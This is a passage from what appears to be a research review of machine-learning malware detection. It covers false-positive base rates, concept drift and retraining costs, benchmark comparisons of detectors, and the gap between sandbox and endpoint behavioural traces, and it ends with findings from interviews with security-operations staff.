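A better detection rate would hardly help. If the model caught all 100 malicious files with a 1% false positive rate, its precision would still be 1.0%. At a 93% detection rate, it could flag no more than about one benign file in 11,000 for half of its alarms to be correct. Researchers can't measure such a low rate well on EMBER, because the model would flag only about nine of the 100,000 benign test files.

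Axelsson (1999) made this argument about intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*: a system's false-alarm rate limits its performance more than the share of attacks it detects does. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2012) reproduce Axelsson's example, which has a single security officer, a million log records a day, and one or two intrusions that leave ten records each. At most 20 of the million records come from an attack, so even a detector that caught all of them would need a false-positive rate of 0.002% for half its alarms to be right.

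The ratio of one malicious file in 10,000 is also an assumption, and it is harsher on a classifier than the ratios of roughly one in 86 and one in 56 in earlier sections. The right ratio for a model inside a product is hard to guess because other filters remove files before the model scores them. Blocklists remove familiar malware, which makes malware rarer among the remaining files. Allowlists, which hold fingerprints of programs known to be harmless, remove benign files and so make malware more common.

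There is no agreed limit on false positives either. Botacin and Gomes, in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, put the currently accepted rate at about 1% or less, whereas Joyce and colleagues ask for less than 0.1% for many tasks. Either rate would be far too high for a product that let a model judge every file on every computer with no other safeguard. Vendors worry about false positives, Botacin and Gomes explain, because a customer whose legitimate software stops working is likely to remove the antivirus product and never buy it again.

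A false positive can disable an entire computer. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus product misidentified svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, as malware on Windows XP computers. Affected machines restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The mistake came from a signature rather than a learned model, and McAfee withdrew the signature within hours. A set of decision trees, by contrast, has no single faulty rule to remove, so the vendor has to retrain it or add an exception for the file.

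### Old training data, new malware

Concept drift is change over time in the files a detector scans, which makes its training data less representative. Attackers write new malware families and rework old ones, and ordinary software changes too. Cross-validation hides the effect because it mixes files of all dates across the training and test sets. A model may then train on a variant from 2017 and raise its score by recognising the variant's 2015 predecessor.

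*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) proposed three rules for a fairer test. Every training file must be older than every test file. Within each test period, the benign and malicious files must come from the same dates, since a model could otherwise learn to tell old programs from new ones. The test data must also contain a realistic share of malware. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) had already set a stricter rule, that the training labels must also predate the test files. A label downloaded today reflects what antivirus companies have learned since the file appeared.

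Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) applied the *TESSERACT* rules to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They tested DREBIN, a published detector, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that reads the same features. The table shows F1 scores for malware.

| Training and test data | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed dates, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mixed dates, 10% malware | 0.85 | 0.84 |
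| Training files older than test files, 10% malware | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Both corrections matter, but on these apps the dates cost more than the share of malware.

To follow a model as it ages, Kan and colleagues calculate its F1 score for each month and then take the area under the resulting curve. With monthly scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, this is

AUT = (1/(*n* − 1)) × the sum of (*s*ₖ + *s*ₖ₊₁)/2 for *k* from 1 to *n* − 1

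which is close to a plain average of the months. Trained on apps from 2014 alone, DREBIN scored 0.50 over the next four years and DeepDrebin 0.49. DREBIN began at 0.75 in the first three months and ended at 0.14 in the last three. The decline wasn't steady, however. The score was down to 0.31 at the start of the third year and back up to 0.55 shortly before the final drop.

Over the four years, DREBIN missed 13,251 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 3,201 benign ones. This imbalance makes an outdated model harder to notice, because staff see the false alarms but get no alert when the model misses malware.

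These figures may not carry over to other data. In *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) found striking differences in detectors' performance between two Android datasets from the same period. Kan and colleagues found much milder drift in Windows programs. A decision-tree model trained on the first three months of EMBER's 2017 data scored 0.80 over the following 21 months. Its score dropped noticeably after January 2018, when EMBER's deliberately harder files begin. A similar test of malicious PDF detection gave 0.97, but it covered only ten weeks.

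### What it costs to keep a model current

The obvious remedy is to retrain the model, which Kan and colleagues did every month with different numbers of newly labelled apps. When they labelled only some of the apps, they chose the ones the model was least certain about.

| Apps labelled each month | Labels over four years | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
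| 10% | 20,127 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling the first 1% of apps brings almost half of the possible improvement. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company could label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, 1,993 labels take 25 days' work spread over four years, while 201,490 would take nearly seven years. They also tried quarantining doubtful apps for a person to check. For DREBIN, this quarantined 29,391 apps and raised the score only to 0.54, a much smaller improvement per app checked than labelling 1,993 apps and retraining.

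Computing time is a minor burden, at least for decision trees. In the EXE-Bench tests described below, extracting features from 600,000 programs and training on them took about seven hours, of which training took four minutes. A later update would require extracting features only from the new files.

Correct labels are harder to get and arrive late because antivirus products often miss a new malicious file at first. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) reports that researchers wait from ten days to more than two years before using a label, and that antivirus products took about 19 days to detect most of the threats in two collections.

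Botacin and Gomes simulated delays in labelling with DREBIN's Android apps, which they sorted by date and divided into 250 periods of 500 apps. They measured users' exposure, which counts a missed malicious app again in every period until the model detects it. Retraining whenever the data seemed to have changed cut exposure by about half. When labels arrived 81 periods late, exposure was 50% higher than with immediate labels, and with longer delays retraining didn't help at all. Provisional labels from a second classifier made up for short delays but only partly for long ones. The measure probably exaggerates the harm, because it treats every missed app as a threat for as long as the simulation runs, whereas attackers abandon old malware. The periods are also measured in apps rather than time, so the results don't translate into days.

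Researchers disagree about whether software can detect when a model needs retraining. In the published version of the survey quoted above, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2024) conclude that drift detectors do not work as intended under realistic conditions, where labels are late and malware is rare. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, are more optimistic. One of their methods learns what a batch of files looks like and reports drift when the share of unusual files changes, which requires no labels. Retraining only when it reported drift was nearly as accurate as retraining on every batch. But their models only had to tell five Android malware families apart, and they tuned the models on the test files, which they acknowledge makes the results an upper bound on performance. Even if the method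 works elsewhere, somebody still has to label the new files for each retraining.

Drift therefore explains the neglect of published models much better than it explains any weakness in vendors' products. A vendor receives new files from its customers every day and can spread the cost of labelling over all those customers. A research group usually publishes a model once, so a company that installed it would have to collect files, label them and retrain the model itself, or accept that the model would miss more and more malware.

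### Thirty detectors on the same test

Most papers test their own model on their own data, which makes the results hard to compare. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) runs the same tests of accuracy, ageing, evasion and speed on 30 static Windows malware detectors, which share six basic designs. One detector, like EMBER's model, uses decision trees on hand-built features. Five are neural networks that read the file directly, including MalConv and an image classifier. The other 24 are variants of four of these networks, built to guarantee that small changes to a file won't change the verdict.

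All 30 models trained on about 600,000 programs from EMBER's 2017 collection. The score at deployment is the F1 score on another 75,000 programs from that collection. For the score over time, Ponte and colleagues sorted about 43,500 programs from a different collection, gathered in 2022, by build date into ten periods between January 2019 and April 2022. They averaged the periods' F1 scores, giving more weight to periods with more files.

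Evasion means changing a malicious program so that it does the same harm but a detector no longer recognises it. To test this, Ponte and colleagues ran automated attacks on programs from EMBER's test set. The attacks altered or added content that doesn't affect what the program does, and the added content sometimes came from harmless software. The evasion score is roughly the average share of altered programs that a model still detects as the alterations grow from a few bytes to several megabytes.

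The speed score is e^(−*t*), where *t* is the average time in seconds to classify a file on an ordinary processor. A model that takes a tenth of a second scores 0.90, and one that takes three seconds scores 0.05. The overall score is the plain average of all four scores. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | At deployment | Over time | Evasion | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
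| Decision trees on hand-built features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDNN, a network that reads the first 100 kilobytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| MalConv, a network that reads the first 2 megabytes | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv, a network that looks for short byte patterns | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18, the image classifier | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
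| MalConv with random deletions, for a guarantee | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

The best and worst of these models differ by only 0.03 at deployment, so that score alone gives a company little reason to choose one over another. The other tests show clearer differences. MalConv matches the decision trees at deployment but loses almost half its score over time and detects few of the altered programs. The image classifier fails against even the mildest alterations. The guarantees did not help MalConv because they hold only for small changes, and checking a hundred randomised copies of each file takes far too long.

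### How much the EXE-Bench scores can prove

The fall from 0.99 to 0.78 is probably not all due to age. Ponte and colleagues divided the 2017 files into training and test data at random, although Anderson and Roth had split the same collection by date. The random split breaks the first *TESSERACT* rule and makes the starting score too high. The later files also come from a different source, with its own mix of malware. The scores of the six best models mostly fluctuated between 2019 and 2022, but they should have declined if age were the main cause. A change of collection would explain a sudden drop followed by fluctuation at least as well as age would.

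The build dates add to the uncertainty. Ponte and colleagues discarded impossible dates and looked for better ones on VirusTotal. Only a third of the programs were there, and 45% of those had a first submission date after the month they were collected. Build dates may have been the best option available, but Raff and Kapoor found that they are often wrong, especially for malware, as described in the previous section. Errors between 2019 and 2022 do limited harm to the overall score, because they only move a file from one period to another. Leaving out files with implausible dates could do more harm, because it may remove a particular kind of malware. The last period also contains 43% of the files, so the score over time largely reflects programs with build dates in early 2022.

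F1 also combines missed malware and false alarms in one score. Ponte and colleagues set each ordinary model's threshold to give 1% false positives on the 2017 data and kept it for the later files, so a score of 0.78 could mean that the model missed more malware, flagged more benign programs, or both. A company would want to know which, because extra false alarms do more harm when malware is rare.

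Ponte and colleagues tested models trained on data from 2017, which was already old by then, and a vendor would hardly leave a model unchanged for that long. The results are a fair test of a model that somebody downloads and never updates, but a poor guide to how models would rank if a vendor retrained them every week.

The equal weights are also arbitrary, and Ponte and colleagues more or less accept this by offering a website where users can choose their own. Leaving out speed moves one slow but fairly robust variant of BBDNN from 22nd place to 4th. Among the leaders, the decision trees are best at deployment, over time and against evasion, but they score 0.11 lower than BBDNN on speed. That difference is about a tenth of a second per file, which few users would notice, yet it counts as much in the overall score as the trees' whole advantage in the test of performance over time. If speed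 had roughly a third more weight than each of the other tests, BBDNN would win.

BBDNN's resistance to evasion may also be partly accidental. It ignores everything after the first 100 kilobytes, and much of the added content probably ended up beyond that point. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that this gives it an advantage against the attacks they chose. On the other hand, their attacks could make up to 500 attempts and received the model's score each time, which is more information than a product normally reveals. The evasion scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't predict how often a real attacker would succeed. (A later section reports how seriously security staff take this threat.)

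Even with these reservations, a drop from 0.99 to 0.18 is too large to blame on the choice of weights or dates. Vendors already use decision trees, and they have good reason to keep using them and ignore many of the neural networks in the literature. The results do not explain why a company would reject a well-maintained decision-tree model.

### Several detectors together

Vendors can reply that no product relies on a single static model. Some of the same researchers tested that reply in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) by building an open imitation of a commercial product. It first checks files against an allowlist and 236 signatures that raised no false alarms on the training data. Files that match neither go to a decision-tree model that uses EMBER's features. The last stage runs the program in an emulator, software that imitates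 Windows, and passes a record of the program's behaviour to a neural network.

In the simplest version, every file that the first two stages do not flag goes to the emulator. That includes most benign programs, so the average file takes at least four seconds. Other versions use two thresholds for the decision trees' scores. They label files below the lower threshold benign and files above the upper one malicious, and send only the files in between to the emulator. This makes the system about ten times as fast. One such version, which also trained its later stages on fewer files, still detected about 96% of the malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. In a typical fast version, the decision trees classified about 80% of the test files and the signatures about 13%.

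The combined system does not solve the problem of rare malware, because Ponte and colleagues set the false-positive rate of the whole chain at about 1%. In the organisation with a million files, it would still raise about 10,000 false alarms. How detectors share the decision matters more than how many there are. Take two detectors that each catch 93% of malware at 0.1% false positives, and suppose that their errors are independent:

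| Rule for raising an alarm | Malware caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 999,900 benign files |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector flags the file | 99 or 100 | 2,000 |
| Both detectors flag the file | 86 | 1 |

Requiring two models to agree would cut false alarms by less than the assumption of independence implies. Models that learned from the same antivirus labels will often make the same mistakes, and if one flags an unusual benign program, the other is likely to flag it too. The real number of false alarms would lie somewhere between 1 and 1,000.

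Combining detectors helps more against evasion. Ponte and colleagues altered 700 malicious programs and counted an attack as successful if any altered version of a program got past the whole system. Signatures stopped about 75% of attacks on the simplest version of the system when the attacker did not know them, partly because content copied from other software sometimes matched a signature. That share fell to about 25% when the attacker knew the signatures. Biggio and others had already found in *SLIFER* (2025) that signatures blocked added content more often than dynamic analysis did. Signatures can therefore protect a learned model from attacks designed against it, at least as long as the signatures stay secret.

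The changes that made the system fast also made it easier to evade. The simplest and slowest version resisted attacks best overall. In the faster versions, malware that the decision trees scored low enough never reached the emulator. Even failed attacks slowed the system, because more of the altered files needed the slow last stage.

That stage was the weakest. On unaltered files, the system detected less malware when it sent more files to the emulator, and the network trained on the fewest recordings stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. Ponte and colleagues also left out files that the emulator could not process, although a real product has to classify those too. The *SLIFER* study recommends treating such files as benign to avoid many false alarms, which lets through any malware among them. Full virtual machines would give richer recordings than an emulator but would need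 considerably more resources.

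## Does recording what a program does when it runs solve the problem?

An attacker can change a file's bytes in minutes, but a program that steals passwords still has to collect them and send them somewhere. That is the main reason to hope that dynamic analysis will succeed where static models fail. Saad, Briguglio and Elmiligi (2019), in *The Curious Case of Machine Learning In Malware Detection*, expected it to "dominate" the next generation of detectors, though not to replace static analysis altogether. They argued that some newer malware makes dynamic analysis necessary. Fileless malware, for example, stays in memory and misuses installed programs, so a static model has no malicious file to examine.

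Saad and colleagues also noticed that detectors did much better in papers than in production. They blamed the cost of constant retraining, verdicts that analysts can't interpret, and malware designed to mislead models, but they ran no experiments. Kaya and colleagues were the first to measure behavioural detectors on computers in real use, and their results were far worse than those earlier papers had reported.

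### From actions to a score

The traces in that study list the files, registry keys and processes that a program creates, the registry keys it deletes, and the processes it injects code into. They also list mutexes, named locks that malware often creates to avoid running twice on one computer. They leave out network traffic. Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues first analysed the collection these traces come from in *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (2021). They counted 150 actions in an average run, 39 of them file creations.

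Suppose a program creates the file `C:\Users\Anna\AppData\Roaming\update.exe`. Software first converts the path to lowercase, removes punctuation, and replaces details such as hardware addresses with general placeholders so that a model can't memorise them. It then splits the path into parts and keeps each part that is among the 10,000 most common in the training traces. It replaces any rarer part, perhaps "anna", with a single marker used for all rare names.

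Kaya and colleagues tested three published designs. The simplest, based on a system called MalDy, counts pairs of neighbouring words in the trace, such as "appdata, roaming". It fits the pairs into 16,384 slots by feature hashing, the method EMBER uses for imports. A neural network then converts the counts into a score. The other two designs, Neurlux and Nebula, are neural networks that read the whole trace in order.

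Such features are closer to behaviour than byte counts are, but a count of path fragments still doesn't directly show that a program will restart at every login. The model has to infer that from the fragments or fit some other pattern that gives the right answer on its training data.

### A million traces from real computers

An antivirus company recorded the endpoint traces on its customers' Windows computers, in over 100 countries, between January and July 2018. The customers ran the programs themselves, and the product recorded only programs that its earlier stages couldn't classify. Kaya and colleagues later labelled a program malicious if more than five VirusTotal engines flagged it. Their dataset contained about a million traces of 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs.

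For comparison, they collected sandbox traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs from the same period. The traces came from two sandboxes, one belonging to the Chinese company Tencent and the other to VirusTotal. They used existing recordings because old malware often stops working once its authors' servers are gone.

The researchers trained the models on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones. Some malicious programs had over 400 endpoint traces, so the researchers drew one trace per program at random, usually from its first day, and averaged the results of 100 draws. The table shows the share of malware detected at a false-positive rate of 1%, where random guessing would detect 1%.

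| Training traces | Test traces | Pair counts | Neurlux design | Nebula design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sandbox | First sandbox | 93.2% | 93.1% | 87.8% |
| First sandbox | Second sandbox | 63.5% | 48.0% | 52.9% |
| First sandbox | Endpoints | 16.7% | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | 49.5% | 43.5% | 42.8% |

These figures are for the settings that worked best on endpoints. With the settings that worked best in the sandbox, the pair-count model reached 95% there but only 11% on endpoints. Training on both sandboxes hardly helped, and the best endpoint result was 17.5%. The simplest design did best on endpoints, so a more advanced network is not an obvious remedy.

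### Only the hard files are left

Because the earlier stages had removed the easy files, the malware in the endpoint test was unlike that in public collections. About 24% of the endpoint malware belonged to no known family, compared with 5% in the sandbox test, and the banking malware Emotet was about fifteen times as common.

Kaya and colleagues measured the effect by resampling the malware in the sandbox test to match the mix of families in the endpoint test. Detection fell from 93% to 63%, even though the model and the sandbox stayed the same.

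*Don't Trust Us* (2026) provides some independent support from a test of 50 malicious Android apps that a static model could not classify. ANY.RUN, a commercial sandbox, ran the apps with nobody interacting with them. It labeled seven malicious and four suspicious, and found no threat in the other 39. The test is small, but it suggests that files that are hard for a static model to classify are often hard for a sandbox too.

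Benign programs are also harder to classify in the endpoint test. Almost 8% of them came from Microsoft, and nearly all of these were updates for its antivirus program. These updates make sensitive changes to a computer, and the endpoint-trained model gave them about two and a half times the average malware score of a benign program. The sandbox test contained only two such updates.

Antivirus products disagree on many of the remaining files. Kaya and colleagues call a file borderline if at least one engine but fewer than 20 flagged it. Borderline files make up 28% of the endpoint test and 16% of the sandbox test. When they removed these files, as many researchers do, the endpoint-trained model's detection rate rose from 49.5% to 66.9%, so a benchmark without them would have overstated the rate.

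Disputed files also add unreliable labels to the training data. Six of the 19 training programs from Roblox, a popular game platform, were labeled malicious, while all 29 in the test set were labeled benign. The model had learned to associate Roblox programs with malware and gave them an average score of 0.40.

Kaya and colleagues raise the same objection to the study by Dambra and colleagues, which found that behaviour adds little to static features for known families. At least 20 engines flagged 93% of the malware in that study, and the benign programs came from a trusted repository. The objection is fair, because a product would settle most of those files before running them. But it doesn't show that behaviour adds more on hard files. Kaya and colleagues had few of the original programs, so they couldn't run a static model on the same test.

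### One program on many machines

For a model trained in a sandbox, the hard files explain a drop from 93% to about 63%. The further drop to 17% is larger, and most of it probably comes from the change of machine. (Some of it must come from the harder benign programs, because the resampling changed only the malware.)

Kaya and colleagues compared traces by compressing them together. If adding one trace to the other barely increases the compressed size, the two are nearly alike and their distance is close to 0. A distance near 1 means they have almost nothing in common.

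| Programs | Both traces from the first sandbox | Both from endpoints | One from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry (ransomware) | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Emotet (banking malware) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Khalesi (steals information) | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Opera (web browser) | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Roblox (game platform) | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Except for Emotet, sandbox traces of related programs are much more alike than endpoint traces are, so even thousands of them give a model only a few patterns to learn from. For the two benign publishers, a sandbox trace differs from an endpoint trace hardly more than two endpoint traces differ from each other. The problem there comes more from using a single machine than from the sandbox being artificial. Malware traces differ more between sandbox and endpoint than between endpoints, so malware seems to react to the sandbox itself.

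A program's behaviour can depend on the machine, as Avllazagaj and colleagues show with a sample of the Ramnit worm. When the sample runs with an ordinary user's rights on a vulnerable version of Windows 7, it exploits a flaw to gain more rights and creates dozens of mutexes in the process. On other versions, or with an administrator's rights, it skips this step. Many sandboxes run Windows 7, so an analyst could mistake the mutexes for a reliable sign of Ramnit. Across the whole collection, a typical malicious program performed at least 59 more actions in the longest quarter of its runs than in the shortest quarter, compared with a difference of eight for a typical benign program.

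What a program does also depends on user input. The Roblox launcher either downloads a long list of game files or starts a game, depending on what the user clicks. Neither sandbox recorded it starting a game, so a model trained on sandbox recordings had no example of this harmless behaviour.

Sandboxes also add misleading clues. Spotify appeared in 3% of the second sandbox's training traces, all of them from malware. The sandbox's owner had probably installed Spotify to make the machine look like a real user's, and malware that attaches itself to other programs had infected it. A Chinese web browser was a similarly misleading clue in 9% of the first sandbox's traces. Both programs were rare in the endpoint traces, and none of the endpoint training programs that touched them was malicious. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 such clues. Installing programs as bait helps analysts expose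 malware, but it makes the recordings worse as training data.

The model trained on endpoint traces also fails on sandbox traces. It detects only 9% of the malware in the first sandbox and 21% in the second, according to the public results page that Kaya and colleagues maintain. The files in the sandbox tests are easier on the whole, so their difficulty can't be the reason.

A model could in principle reject unfamiliar traces instead of classifying them. Kaya and colleagues tried this with a setting that rejects 15% of the traces from the model's own sandbox. On endpoint traces, the model rejected 68% of the malicious ones and 46% of the benign ones, and it detected only 26% of the malware among the traces it accepted. A person or another tool would have to examine the rejected traces.

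### Malware that hides from the sandbox

Kaya and colleagues cite estimates that 40% to 80% of malware has at least one trick for evading analysis. Such a program may look for signs of a sandbox and stop early if it finds them, which leaves a very short trace. Benign programs have no reason to do this, so the shortest sandbox traces mostly come from malware, and a model learns to give them high malware scores.

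Treating very short traces as a sign of malware raises the score on a sandbox test but is useless on endpoints, where such traces are no more likely than others to come from malware. About a fifth of endpoint traces have fewer than ten actions. The sandbox-trained model detected 15% of the malware in this group, compared with 20% overall.

Kaya and colleagues also compared 30 malware families that appear in both tests. Nine had shorter traces in the sandbox than on endpoints, which suggests evasion. In the sandbox, the model detected 90% of the malware from these nine families and 83% from the other 21. On endpoints, it detected 20% from the nine and 23% from the others, but the 20% is based on only 49 programs, so the reversal could easily be chance. The false clue exists, but these differences are far too small to explain much of the drop to 17%.

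Better sandboxes would help, but they are expensive to build. Bottura, D'Elia and Querzoni write in *PFUZZER* that environment-dependent malware is probably the longest-standing challenge for automatic analysis, and that manual work remains the main way to uncover behaviour that appears only on certain machines.

### Soft labels and invariant learning

Kaya and colleagues tried to repair both kinds of model. For the one trained on endpoints, they began with the disputed labels. An ordinary label is 0 for benign or 1 for malicious, so a program that six engines flagged counts as fully malicious. A soft label can lie in between. If *d* engines flagged a program, its soft label is

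min((*d*/20)^0.75, 1)

A program's soft label is 0.41 if six antivirus engines flag it, 0.59 if ten do, and 1 if 20 or more do. The model can then learn that it is uncertain whether a program is malicious, and a wrong label does less damage. Soft labels raised detection from 49.5% to 50.6% with the pair-count model, and from 43.5% to 49.2% with the Neurlux design.

For the sandbox-trained model, resampling the training malware to match the mix of families in the endpoint training data raised detection from 16.7% to 20.0%. Giving every family equal weight, a standard method in other fields, made the model slightly worse. Anyone using the first method therefore has to know which families currently get past the earlier defences.

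They then added invariant learning to both models. The first part of each model, its encoder, turns a trace into a list of numbers. During training, the researchers gave the encoder pairs of traces of the same program from two different machines, and penalised it when the two lists differed:

total loss = ordinary classification loss − *α* × (average cosine similarity of the pairs)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Training minimizes the total loss, and a larger *α* puts more weight on reducing the influence of anything that depends on the machine, such as Spotify. If *α* is too large, the encoder may give every program nearly the same list.

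| Malware detected on endpoints | Trained in the first sandbox | Trained on endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair-count model | 16.7% | 49.5% |
| With resampled families or soft labels | 20.0% | 50.6% |
| With invariant learning as well | 21.6% | 51.8% |

The method partly did what Kaya and colleagues intended, but it improved detection only slightly. A simple classifier that used the encoder's output to identify which sandbox a trace came from was right 94% of the time before the method was applied and 74% of the time afterwards.

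### How far to trust the figures

The endpoint test contained only about 400 malicious programs, so chance could move a detection rate near 50% by about five percentage points either way. The differences between 93%, 50% and 17% are much too large to be chance, but chance could explain the gains from soft labels and invariant learning, except perhaps for the Neurlux design. Kaya and colleagues also tried four values of *α* and reported the best one for each model, which makes a small gain more likely to be luck.

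They also chose the models' other settings on the test data, because they had too little malware for a separate set. This makes all the endpoint results somewhat too good, so the true gap between sandbox and endpoint is probably wider than the table shows.

Other features of the data make the results too pessimistic. Avllazagaj and colleagues kept only programs that ended normally, which excluded any malware that the vendor's own behavioural detector had recognised and stopped. The test malware had therefore already got past the behavioural stage as well as the static ones. A vendor would also have far more training data. When Kaya and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of their endpoint programs, detection was 35%, 41% and 46%. They reasonably doubt that more data would ever raise detection to sandbox levels, but a vendor with eight times as many programs might gain another 15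 points if the trend continued.

The traces are more than eight years old and come from one company's customers. Malware has changed since then, but the main causes of the gap remain: some files are hard to classify, and machines differ from one another. The models also read each trace to its end, by which time ransomware has already encrypted the victim's files. A detector that had to decide earlier would have less information.

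A detection rate of 50% does not mean that half of all malware gets through. If the earlier stages stop 95% of malware and the behavioural model catches half of the rest, the whole chain stops 97.5%. False alarms are also less of a problem at this stage than the previous section's example of one malicious file in 10,000 would suggest, because about one program in twenty in the endpoint test was malicious. At 1% false positives, roughly 70% of the programs that the endpoint-trained model flagged would be malicious, and 45% of those that the sandbox-trained model flagged. (A product scores every run, however, and benign programs account for 98% of the runs.)

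Kaya and colleagues couldn't test the whole chain. Ponte and colleagues tested a whole chain, but they used an emulator in the last stage, so their test couldn't measure how that stage would perform on customers' machines.

### Behaviour without endpoint traces

Recording what programs do is not enough to make a published model work in the field. Smith and colleagues made a broader proposal, that models should learn named behaviours such as persistence. The results don't refute it, because the three designs learned from fragments of file names. Nobody seems to have tested a model of named behaviours on endpoint traces.

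Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) come closer to the proposal in *Trident*, but they use sandbox reports. They had Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro read the reports of 4,307 malicious programs and write rules for the suspicious actions it found. They then discarded every rule that matched any of 7,006 benign programs or failed other checks, which left 8,648 of about 14,000 rules. Saad and colleagues had asked for similar explanations in 2019, written as if-then rules about behaviour.

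Over the following twelve months of data, the rules alone detected 94% of the malware with a false-positive rate of 1.6%. Static decision trees detected almost as much with a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, but they got worse towards the end of the year, while the rules held steady. When the language model decided unclear cases, the rules missed a smaller share of malware from new families than the trees did in eleven of the twelve months. A majority vote among the trees, the rules and the language model did best, with 96% detection and 0.03% false positives.

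Behavioural data alone does not explain the steadiness. Neurlux, trained on the same reports, declined over the year, as did two simpler behavioural models. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory likewise reports that a baseline for its own behavioural dataset reaches 95% accuracy but deteriorates on newer malware. Saul and colleagues suggest that a language model recognises Spotify as a music service and so won't write a rule about it. That is plausible, but they did not test the rules on endpoint traces, where such mistakes would show. Most of the malware that the rules missed had nearly empty reports, because it had crashed or evaded the sandbox. Such reports contain nothing for rules to match, though learned models treat them as suspicious.

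The programs in that test date from 2019 and 2020, so Gemini's training data may have included some of them. Saul and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with malware from 2026 and again detected 94% of it. They had no new benign programs, so the false-positive rate on recent software is unknown.

Other new work also relies on sandboxes. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026), for example, runs 8,047 programs in a sandbox and turns each report into a graph of files, processes and other items. Researchers have little choice, because to record endpoint traces they would need a product installed on many customers' computers and those customers' consent. A vendor has both, so it can train on endpoint traces, which gave Kaya and colleagues their better result.

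Kaya and colleagues can't share the vendor's traces either, but they offer to run other researchers' detectors on them and publish the scores. The six entries on their results page, all dated March 2025, are their own.

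## What do security staff say about these tools, and how could a test show that a tool helps them?

Security staff help choose a company's detectors, and they decide how to handle many of the alerts. Several groups of researchers have interviewed them about both tasks. The interviews cover alerts of every kind, many from network monitoring, so they apply only partly to malware classifiers.

### Are false alarms the main complaint?

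For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed 18 analysts and managers, 15 of whom said that false positives were not a major problem in their SOC. This contradicts what researchers tend to assume, which is that false alarms are what staff most dislike about automatic detection. A more common complaint was that staff did not know which devices were on the network they were defending. All 18 adjusted their tools by hand to deal with false alarms. One manager said a SOC could eliminate every false positive, but only by missing some real attacks.

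Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, reported nearly the opposite. Of 20 SOC staff who answered their survey, 14 agreed that their monitoring tools frequently raised false alarms and only two disagreed. The researchers also interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs. (The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate.)

The two studies may disagree partly because people mean different things by "false positive". Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees distinguished false alarms from "benign triggers", where a rule works as written but the cause is legitimate. One SOC had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of the supposed 99% to benign triggers. Someone who calls benign triggers noise, rather than false positives,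 could truthfully say that false positives are not a major problem and still spend most of the day on harmless alerts. The studies also sampled different SOCs, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Malware classifiers raise alarms on legitimate software, such as a help desk's remote-control program, and a more accurate model alone won't get rid of these alarms.

Only two of the 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning. That figure probably understates actual use, because ordinary antivirus products contain learned models and respondents may have counted only tools sold as machine learning. In interviews, three staff members gave four reasons between them for low adoption: doubts about commercial products, the lack of a body to certify models for government networks, a shortage of past data for training, and false alarms. Because so few people gave these reasons, they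 are possible causes that may not be common.

### Learned tools beside rules

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, asked more directly about machine learning. They interviewed 18 practitioners recruited between November 2021 and September 2022. Seven were managers and only two were security analysts. The others were engineers, developers, researchers and a penetration tester, who attacks systems to find their weaknesses.

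Participants said that they or their customers would drop a tool that raised too many false alarms. They were more forgiving of missed attacks, since every tool misses some and another tool may catch them. They liked learned tools for finding patterns too complex to write as rules. Rules suit well-defined threats, and staff can correct a faulty rule faster than a faulty model. Ten of the 18 participants used rules and learned tools together, much as Bridges and colleagues recommended after the Oak Ridge test.

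Mink and colleagues conclude that errors, especially false positives, are a key barrier to adoption, although researchers usually blame the difficulty of understanding a model's output. Their counts don't clearly show that errors matter more. Ten participants named effectiveness as a factor in choosing a tool, and ten named usability, which includes understanding the output. One developer said that statistical products are less common than signature-based ones because people can't explain them. Participants' strong words about false alarms support the conclusion better than the counts do.

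Rules can be hard to understand too. One manager described staff searching for the author of a rule to ask what it meant.

Only four participants said resistance to attack influenced their choice of tools, and participants generally thought learned models were harder to evade than rules. The EXE-Bench results show that this confidence is misplaced for some published models. The interviews suggest that buyers pay little attention to evasion, so it is probably not why they reject models, however serious the threat is.

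### What an explanation adds

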